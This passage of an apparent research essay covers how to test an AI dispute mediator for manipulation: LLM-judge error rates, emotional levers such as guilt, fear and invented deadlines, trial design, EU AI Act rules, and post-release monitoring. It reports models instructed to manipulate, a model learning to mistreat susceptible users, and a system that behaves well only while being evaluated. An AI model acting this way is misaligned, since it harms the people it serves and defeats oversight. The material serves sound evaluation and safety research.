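As in the conspiracy experiments, participants' own ratings were a poor guide to manipulation. On a five-point scale, they rated the version instructed to manipulate at 4.24 for helpfulness on policy and the other version at 4.25. They rated the version instructed to manipulate as slightly less balanced, at 3.50 compared with 3.70.

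### What a judge's mistakes do to a low rate

The judge was about 95% accurate on clear examples. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human readers in only 57% of cases, and the readers confirmed 70% of its flags. In a small check with experts, their agreement with the judge was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts agreed with ordinary readers even less, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be the readers' mistakes, but nobody seems to have a firm standard for borderline cases.

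We can work out how such mistakes affect the totals. Let p be the true share of replies with a cue, s the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of clean replies that it flags by mistake. Then

flagged share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and so p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f). On clear examples, s was about 0.94. The next table uses that figure with several values of f:

| Clean replies flagged by mistake | True rate if the judge flags 8.8% | True rate if the judge flags 30.3% |
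|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4% | 32% |
| 2% | 7.4% | 31% |
| 4% | 5.3% | 29% |
| 8% | 0.9% | 26% |

False alarms would hardly change the higher figure, but they could account for most of the lower one. The judge checks each reply for eight cues, so it has eight chances to wrongly flag a clean one. If it wrongly saw each cue in 1% of clean replies, and these mistakes were independent, it would flag nearly 8% of them. The accuracy figures are for single cues, so they do not show how often the judge wrongly found at least one of the eight.

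Another part of the study makes the worst case unlikely. In some conversations with simulated participants, the researchers instructed Gemini only to help the person decide. The judge flagged 1.9% of those replies, so its false alarms in that setting can't have been much more common than that. They may be more common when Gemini is arguing for something, since forceful but fair arguments can look like pressure. A true rate between 5% and 8% seems a reasonable guess.

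The simulated conversations also produced far more cues than the real ones when Gemini had a side to argue. Cues appeared in 22.3% of its replies to simulated users when it had only a goal, and in 64.5% when it had instructions to manipulate. Simulated users cost little to run, and developers can safely test nastier messages on them, but they shouldn't report the resulting rates as if they described real use.

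For a mediator, people should read a random sample of the messages that the judge did not flag, as well as those it did. If they read 300 unflagged messages and find no cue, probably fewer than 1% of all unflagged messages contain one. Using the same judge to compare two versions of the mediator also removes some of the error, but not all of it, because the judge may wrongly flag more messages from the version that writes more emotionally.

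### Which feelings a mediator can change

The eight cues would miss many of a mediator's most useful tricks. Flattery isn't among them, and neither is leaving out an option. They come from the broader map of persuasion by El-Sayed and colleagues, who group the features of AI systems that help them to persuade under six mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What it might look like in the jersey dispute | Risk of harm in the process |
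|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | The mediator invents an offer or poses as a legal expert | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | It makes the buyer feel guilty or threatens to end the session | Higher |
| Seeming human | It claims to know how she feels | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | It flatters her or copies her tone | Intermediate |
| Changing how choices appear | It puts a low offer first or leaves out the claim procedure | Intermediate |
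| Personalisation | It mentions her nephew because she did | Lower |

El-Sayed and colleagues rank the mechanisms by how likely they are to impair a person's reasoning, but say the ranking is inexact. I expect a mediator that leaves out the claim procedure to harm buyers more than one that gives an insincere compliment, although both mechanisms have the same rank. A developer should adapt the list of cues to the product before counting them.

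The next step is to work out which feelings affect whether people sign. El-Sayed and colleagues cite research in which anger sometimes made people argue back, while guilt made them more likely to agree. A mediator could therefore get more settlements by lowering one feeling or by raising the other, and a test that measured only anger would miss half of this. A first map might look like this:

| Feeling | How the mediator could change it | What to check |
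|---|---|---|
| Anger | Restating the complaint, or changing the subject | Whether the buyer can still explain her complaint before she signs |
| Guilt | Telling her that her review is ruining the seller | Whether this is true, and whether the seller hears about the harm to her |
| Fear | Warning her what happens if they don't settle | Whether the warning matches what happened in past disputes |
| Haste | Mentioning a deadline | Whether the deadline exists |
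| Trust in the seller | Stressing what the two have in common | Whether sellers do what she expects |
| Trust in the mediator | Praising her, or professing to understand | Whether she still checks the terms herself |

Researchers can safely fill in this map using role-played disputes. They can ask both parties how they feel before, during and after the chat, rather than guess from their messages. They can then remove one kind of mediator message at a time. If fewer disputes settle when the mediator stops soothing people, some of its success depended on soothing. That doesn't prove manipulation, but it identifies the settlements that need a closer look. The map could also help a developer decide which feelings to exclude from the mediator's reward during training.

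### A trial with real disputes

Role play can't show whether anyone will regret losing real money. To find that out, the platform needs a trial with real disputes, with both parties' informed consent and only small claims at first. The trial should randomly assign whole disputes rather than individual users, because the buyer and seller share one chat and the mediator affects both.

A trial with three groups would be enough. One group has no mediator, one has the mediator the company wants to release, and one has a plainer version that only restates complaints, explains the rules and proposes trades. If the plainer version settles nearly as many disputes with less regret, the company has little excuse for releasing the full version. If the plainer version settles far fewer, and people are still happy a month later with the extra settlements the full version produced, calming people does real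 good. Without the plainer version, the trial could only show whether mediation as a whole helped.

Several weeks after the chat, the researchers show each party the listing and the claim rules, then ask whether they still accept the terms. A settlement counts as regretted if either party says no. The researchers should record buyers' and sellers' answers separately, and note who had the better claim when a photograph or delivery record can establish it. They should also ask people who did not settle whether they now wish they had, because the test should credit a mediator for talking people out of a hopeless dispute.

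It is tempting to compare regret among the people who settled, but this can mislead. Suppose the results per 1,000 disputes look like this:

| Invented results | No mediator | AI mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes settled | 500 | 800 |
| Settlements that someone regrets | 50 | 80 |
| Settlements that both parties still accept | 450 | 720 |
| Regret as a share of settlements | 10% | 10% |
| Regret as a share of all disputes | 5% | 8% |

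If only settled disputes are counted, the mediator appears to make no difference to regret. But the 800 disputes that settled with its help include about 300 that would otherwise have failed, and the people in those disputes may be angrier, poorer or more stubborn than the rest. Regret should therefore be compared across all 1,000 disputes in each group, because random assignment made the full groups alike but not the 500 and 800 disputes that settled.

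It is essential to count the benefits as well. By the same numbers, the mediator adds 30 regretted settlements per 1,000 disputes, but also 270 that both parties still accept. Many people would accept that trade-off in disputes over jerseys, particularly if the platform let people reopen a settlement within a month. It would look worse if most of the 30 involved buyers with sound claims who had given up a full refund. The company should decide what it will tolerate before it sees the results, because afterwards it will find reasons to accept almost any result.

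To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in regret from 5% to 8%, researchers need about 1,055 disputes in each group, according to the formula used earlier for settlement rates. If they lose touch with 20% of the parties, they need to start with about 1,320 in each group, or nearly 4,000 across three groups. A large sales platform may handle that many disputes in a few days.

Starting with more disputes makes up for the missing responses, but not for any difference between the people who answer and those who don't. Suppose 8% of those who answer in the mediator's group report regret. If none of the fifth who don't answer regret settling, the true rate is 6.4%. If they are fed up with the platform and 20% of them regret settling, it is 10.4%. This 4-point gap is larger than the 3-point rise the trial is meant to detect. Paying people to answer would help, as would checking the platform's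 records for reopened disputes and complaints from those who didn't.

One seller may have hundreds of disputes, and its habits would then count hundreds of times. The simplest remedy is to include only one dispute from each seller. The researchers should also repeat the survey after six months, because there is evidence from international crises that the advantage of pressured agreements can fade.

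### What the law and developers' own rules require

A company might run this trial because it cares about its users, or because it has to satisfy a regulator. The main legal rule in the European Union is Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans several uses of AI outright. Breaking it can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the ban on manipulation has four conditions, all of which must hold:

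1. Someone puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

An invented deadline could easily meet the first three conditions. The jersey case would probably fail the fourth, because half the price of a jersey is not a significant loss for most people. A mediator that hurried a tenant out of her home might well meet it. The factors listed by the European Commission include severity, the number of people affected, their vulnerability and whether the harm can be undone. But the Commission also says the effect must be significant in each individual case, so a million small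 lost refunds may not be enough. The examples in *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, include chatbots that promote self-harm and toys that set children dangerous challenges, which are much more serious than a quarrel over a review.

A good purpose can also keep a system outside the ban. The European Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The ban does not cover it, because the health benefit outweighs the temporary discomfort. If manipulation is wrong in itself, the chatbot would still need a justification, and asking smokers for consent would be an obvious first step.

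The guidelines are stricter about intention than many philosophical accounts. They cover a system that learns to manipulate or deceive because this improves its performance, even if nobody wanted it to. Such behaviour is very close to an instrumental side effect. The guidelines exempt manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the company has taken suitable precautions against significant harm. A company would struggle to call false deadlines incidental if they became more common during training because they produced settlements. It would also struggle to show that it had taken precautions if it had never checked for false deadlines.

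Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) points out that the guidelines are not binding, though they are meant to make enforcement consistent. For small disputes, ordinary consumer law may matter more. The European Commission notes that the European directive on unfair commercial practices does not require significant harm. A practice can violate the directive if it is likely to change an average consumer's decision, and even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts that decision. A mediator that tells the buyer only the discouraging facts about refund claims is at least open to challenge.

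Article 5 also bans using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons, according to Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines*. The ban could affect a mediator that listens to two colleagues and adjusts its tone when one sounds angry. The Act defines emotion recognition systems as working from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so a mediator that only reads typed messages is probably outside the ban. A company that plans to add voice to a workplace product should take legal advice first.

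Outside work and education, emotion recognition counts as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The new bans in those amendments concern intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, not manipulation. The guidelines also consider whether customers know their emotions are being analysed. Analysing emotions with customers' knowledge, to support them better, is an example of lawful persuasion, while secretly reading their mood to charge them more is manipulation.

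The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice for companies that make general-purpose models. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the code, like the Act, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. This makes testing difficult, because an ethical experiment can't cause significant harm to find out whether a system would. Researchers can measure a changed mind or a small payment that a participant regrets, but someone must then judge what the same influence would do when more is at stake.

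Developers also have their own rules. El-Sayed and colleagues reviewed company policies in 2024 and found that they mostly dealt with harmful outcomes, for example by forbidding content that encourages self-harm. Since then, Google DeepMind has published results on manipulation in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's procedure for assessing severe risks. Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have mentioned manipulation or related ideas in model cards or in specifications of how their models should behave. OpenAI has also promised to block releases over sycophancy. These commitments are useful, but a company can rewrite its own rules, and a general specification will rarely cover how a mediator should handle an angry buyer with a good case.

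The trial would serve these standards in different ways:

| Standard | What matters under it | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulation | Impaired decisions and significant harm | How much people lost in settlements they regret |
| AI Act, emotions at work | Whether the system infers emotions there, and from what | A check of the design, with no trial needed |
| EU consumer law | Practices likely to mislead an average consumer | Counts of false statements and omissions |
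| EU Code of Practice | Mainly harmful outcomes | Regret and losses, then a judgement about higher stakes |
| Developers' conduct rules | How the model behaves | Counts of manipulative cues |
| Human mediators' code | A free and informed choice by the parties | What people understood when they signed, and whether they still accept the terms |

The last of these is the most demanding. An AI mediator could comply with the AI Act because the sums involved are small, and still behave much worse than we would expect of a person doing the same job.

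The AI Act doesn't apply to research and testing before a system reaches the market, so a laboratory may study deceptive techniques that would be illegal in a product. The European Commission adds that this exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. Tests with role-played disputes would therefore normally be exempt, but a company running a trial with customers' own refunds would have to comply with the Act.

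### Problems that appear only after release

Most people in a trial would use the mediator once. The conversations in the Google DeepMind experiments were also short, and El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long use allows influence in steps too small to notice. Parents who consult the same mediator every week for three years may come to treat its suggestions as the normal way to settle things. One of them might give up a weekend, then a holiday, without any single decision seeming worth regretting. To detect this, researchers would have to follow the same families for years and compare the whole series of agreements with what each parent wanted at the start.

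A trial on a small share of disputes also wouldn't show how a whole market adapts. If sellers learn that the mediator usually proposes a partial refund, dishonest ones may start sending the wrong jersey and offering half the money back. Reviews may become less informative as more buyers give them up as part of a settlement. These effects grow with the number of people using the system, so they could be absent from a trial of 4,000 disputes but serious a year later. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own research. They studied one person at a time, so their results provide little evidence about effects on groups or society.

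Vulnerable people are hard to study because there may be few of them in the sample. Williams and colleagues found that a model could learn to mistreat the 2% of simulated users who were susceptible, and not the others. Two per cent of 1,320 disputes is about 26, enough to detect only a very large harm. A developer could recruit more vulnerable people, such as those who are afraid of conflict or in debt, and give them extra safeguards and an easy way to stop. Simulated users can help the developer decide whom to recruit, but they can't replace real participants.

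The law protects these groups unevenly. A second ban in Article 5 covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely. The European Commission says this ban does not cover loneliness or grievances, because anyone can experience them, although the general ban on manipulation might. An angry buyer almost always has a grievance, so she would have to rely on the general ban.

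A system may also behave differently when it is being tested. The European Commission's examples of deception include a system that learns to recognise an evaluation, behaves well until it ends, and then reverts to its earlier behaviour. A trial on ordinary disputes is harder to recognise than a set of artificial prompts, which is another reason to run one. A company that updates its model every few weeks will also soon be running a mediator that nobody has tested. Repeating the full trial after every update is impractical, but the company can rerun the cue counts on a fixed set of disputes and hold back any version that does worse.

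El-Sayed and colleagues recommend monitoring the system after release and giving users a dedicated way to report manipulation. Reports alone will miss people who never realised they had been manipulated, and those people matter most. The platform could therefore keep sending a small random share of disputes through the process without a mediator, and keep asking both groups a month later whether they still accept the terms. The drawback is that some people in the unmediated group will fail to settle a dispute that the mediator could have resolved. A platform that handles a million disputes a year and holds back 1% would have 10,000 for comparison, enough to reveal a rise in regret that the original trial was too small to detect.
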